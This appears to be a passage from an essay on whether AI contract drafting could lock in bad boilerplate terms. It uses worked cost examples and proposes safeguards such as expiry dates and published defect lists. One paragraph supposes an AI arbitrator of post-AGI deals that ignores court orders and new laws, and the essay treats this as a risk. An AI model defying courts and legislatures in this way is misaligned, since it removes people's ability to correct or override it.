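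Suppose 20 companies share a purchasing agreement that sets the late fee too high. Each company has a 95% chance of supporting any sensible correction, regardless of what the others do. By majority vote, nearly every correction would pass. If all 20 must agree, each correction has only a 36% chance of passing. The unanimity rule is also hard to replace, since that takes the same 20 votes. Freezing this rule does more damage than freezing the late fee alone, which costs the companies a limited sum each year, because it preserves most of their later mistakes as well.

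In the Forethought series, MacAskill notes that the Outer Space Treaty repeatedly names the Moon but covers the rest of the solar system with the phrase "other celestial bodies", although those bodies hold far more resources. He suggests that new space laws could require international agreement for any claim to resources beyond the solar system, and that such a clause could probably pass now without much opposition. If he is right, a careless clause could pass just as easily.

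Boilerplate could contribute to value lock-in more directly through the organisations that build AI. MacAskill argues that if one project developed superintelligence, its governing board would probably have the final say on changes to the AI's constitution and on anything it left unclear. If that project came to dominate the world, a voting clause in its charter, perhaps copied from an ordinary company's, could affect who held power indefinitely. The copied clause could become a rule that a powerful AI enforced, though copying alone wouldn't make it permanent.

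This depends on several uncertain steps. People competing to control such a project would read its voting clause closely, but they might pay less attention to the terms for a deadlock between directors or a conflict between the charter and another document.

MacAskill also thinks the framers of the US Constitution may have shaped the very long-term future, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on the same liberal ideas. But the framers argued over the text at length, so the example shows how much old wording could matter rather than what careless copying can do.

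### Why most contract terms won't last

Most contracts end within a few years, and the parties can change the terms at each renewal. Replacing old terms this way can be slow even when everyone uses the new clause in new contracts, as the turnover of old bonds showed. If a tool copies the old clause into the renewal, the clause isn't replaced at all.

Competition between suppliers helps only if customers compare their terms. Hanson's review adds that competition can also produce uniformity, because the most successful values become the most common. Boilerplate probably spreads in a similar way, except that a clause can succeed because it is easy to copy, even if it isn't good.

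Legislatures can override private contracts, as Congress did with LIBOR. Credit Slips' *Rewriting Frankenstein Contracts* (2009) points to an older example from the 1930s New Deal, when the American government cancelled clauses in existing contracts that let creditors demand payment in gold, without asking the creditors.

Providers also retrain and replace their models often. A new model may repeat an old term, but each release gives the provider a chance to correct the default.

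A bad term could last for centuries only if all four of these protections kept failing. A concentration of power could make them fail together, but copying would not. A world government would have no foreign competitors, and an AI-enforced constitution could stop later legislatures from changing the rules.

Private agreements might also escape some of these protections. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* considers contracts for sharing the wealth and influence that AGI may bring. Courts typically wouldn't enforce some of these deals, so the parties might rely on AI to arbitrate and enforce them. If that AI ignored court orders and new laws, a badly drafted term could last as long as the AI did. The parties could reduce this risk by requiring the AI to obey the courts, but that would weaken the guarantee of enforcement that made using AI attractive.

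### When uniformity is worth a delay

AI drafting on its own is therefore unlikely to cause near-permanent lock-in. The more common problem is a bad term that lasts a few extra years, and the savings from uniform contracts may outweigh that harm.

Suppose companies in one industry sign 1,000 contracts of one type each year, and AI drafting makes those contracts more uniform. This saves $200 per contract, or $2 million over ten years. But the shared wording contains a defect that costs an average of $500 per contract, and uniformity makes lawyers slower to correct it. Each added year of delay costs $500,000, so the ten-year savings would cover up to four years of added delay.

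The loss from AI drafting includes only the delay it adds to correcting the clause. If lawyers would have corrected the clause in six years without AI but take nine years with it, the added delay is three years and the companies gain $500,000 overall. If the added delay is five years, they lose $500,000. The break-even point depends on the chance of a defect but not on the number of contracts, which multiplies the savings and the losses equally. If there were a 50% chance that the shared wording was defective, the companies could expect to break even at a delay of eight years. If the defect were certain and nobody ever corrected it, uniformity would cost them $300,000 a year for as long as they used the clause.

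Next, suppose all the contracts can fail at once. The $500 average might come from a 1% chance that a faulty contract causes a $50,000 loss. If the contracts fail independently, about ten of each year's 1,000 will fail. If they all depend on one court ruling, there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all do. After four years of delay, a ruling against them would affect 4,000 contracts and cost $200 million.

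The average loss is the same in both cases, so the break-even point stays at four years if companies care only about averages. But simultaneous failures often make each loss larger, because customers all need a replacement supplier in the same week and some of the companies that owe them money go bankrupt. If each loss doubles, the break-even delay falls to two years.

Outsiders may bear some of the cost too. If each faulty contract also costs other people $300, each year of delay does $800,000 of damage, and the break-even delay for society is two and a half years. The companies' own break-even delay is still four years, because they don't pay the extra $300. A three-year delay would then benefit the companies but leave society worse off.

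| Case | Cost of each added year of delay | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|
| Separate failures, with all losses falling on the parties | $500,000 | 4 years |
| All contracts fail at once, doubling each loss | $1 million | 2 years |
| Separate failures, with another $300 per contract falling on outsiders | $800,000 | 2.5 years |
| All contracts fail at once, doubling both kinds of loss | $1.6 million | 15 months |

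A ruling that defeated thousands of contracts would be widely noticed and would probably lead to a quick correction, whereas ten scattered failures a year might never attract attention. The correction would still come too late for the contracts already defeated.

These problems may have combined in American mortgages during the financial crisis that began in 2007. Investors owned large pools of home loans, and a contract called a pooling and servicing agreement governed how the company collecting the payments could treat borrowers who fell behind. Gelpern and Levitin (2009), in *Rewriting Frankenstein Contracts*, argue that these agreements restricted changes to the loans and were themselves hard to amend for several reasons. They write that such rigid contracts, when widespread, can act as "social suicide pacts" because courts must enforce them despite the harm to outsiders.

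Rigid terms can make sense for the parties to any one agreement. Investors may want to stop the company collecting loan payments from giving away their money too easily. But when millions of borrowers fall behind together, the same terms can contribute to a wave of foreclosures that harms the whole economy. Gelpern and Levitin wanted legislation to remove the restrictions, and thought a procedure as comprehensive as bankruptcy might be necessary where several kinds of rigidity combined. *What Do Subprime Securitization Agreements Say About Mortgage Modification?* examines how far the agreements actually forbade changes to loans. If most of them allowed changes, the contracts are less to blame for the foreclosures.

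### Safeguards

Five safeguards could shorten the delay or limit the damage when a freeze lasts for years or decades. None of them would do much against a ruler whose AI enforced a constitution.

**Expiry dates** stop rules from lasting through inertia, because someone has to act to keep them. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. MacAskill proposes in the Forethought series that major new laws and institutions end after a period such as 20 years unless lawmakers renew them. The limit could also be a fixed amount of computation, which would bring the date forward if AI made the world change faster. His example is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, and its permanent agreements took effect about nine years later. The temporary start helped persuade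 other countries to join.

A scheduled review is much weaker than an expiry date. The UN Charter placed a proposal for a review conference on the General Assembly's agenda for 1955, and the Assembly and the Security Council both voted to hold one "at an appropriate time". According to Sharei, the Assembly set up a committee to choose the date and renewed its mandate six times, but the committee never agreed on one. In 1967 the Assembly kept the committee but gave it no further deadline. The old rules stayed in force, so the countries they favoured lost nothing by waiting. But MacAskill expects that if rules really did expire, countries might spend heavily on gaining influence before each renewal.

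**Easy amendment** reduces the need for everyone's consent, and is most valuable for rules that control other rules. But it also helps a majority exploit a minority. Bratton and Levitin favour repealing section 316(b), the part of the Trust Indenture Act that rules out majority votes on payment terms, but want courts to revive a duty of good faith between creditors at the same time. That duty would let a judge strike down an abusive vote without giving every creditor a veto.

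The amendment rule should probably be harder to change than the rest of the contract. Otherwise, a temporary majority could get the terms it wanted and then require unanimity for any further change. MacAskill calls the general problem the "lock-in paradox", meaning that society has to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson replies in his review that a central power strong enough to prevent lock-in could easily cause it. A trade association that maintains a standard contract poses a much smaller version of this danger, and members can limit it by keeping the right to leave.

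**Dated templates** would help users who don't know how old a clause is. A provider could mark each clause with the date of its last legal review, and a drafting tool could warn users about any clause not reviewed for three years. This would be inexpensive and would help tools give more weight to recent practice. But an old clause may still be sound, and someone could change the date without reading the clause.

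**Using varied models** would make errors less correlated. If four tools supplied four different clauses to equal shares of the market, one ruling would affect about 250 of each year's 1,000 contracts instead of all of them. But the companies would lose some of the $200 saving, and different models make many of the same mistakes. It would be better to keep one standard clause and vary the reviewers, including some people who know the clause's history. That would preserve most of the saving and make it more likely that somebody notices a fault.

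**Published defect lists** help with both discovery and coordination. A trade association could list known faults and replacement wording, and drafting tools could check every contract against the list. In the example, a list that brought the correction forward by one year would save $500,000 without making the contracts less uniform. Of the five safeguards, this looks the most promising for ordinary boilerplate. West's articles about faulty merger clauses suggest that publication isn't enough, so the association should also set a date for its members to switch.

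A public list would also help anyone looking for contracts to exploit. A fund could use it to find vulnerable bonds and buy them before the government replaced them. Software companies often fix a security flaw before they publish the details, but a party to a signed contract usually can't fix a clause alone. If a fault would be very profitable to exploit, the association could privately notify the affected parties and give them time to negotiate an amendment before it published the details.
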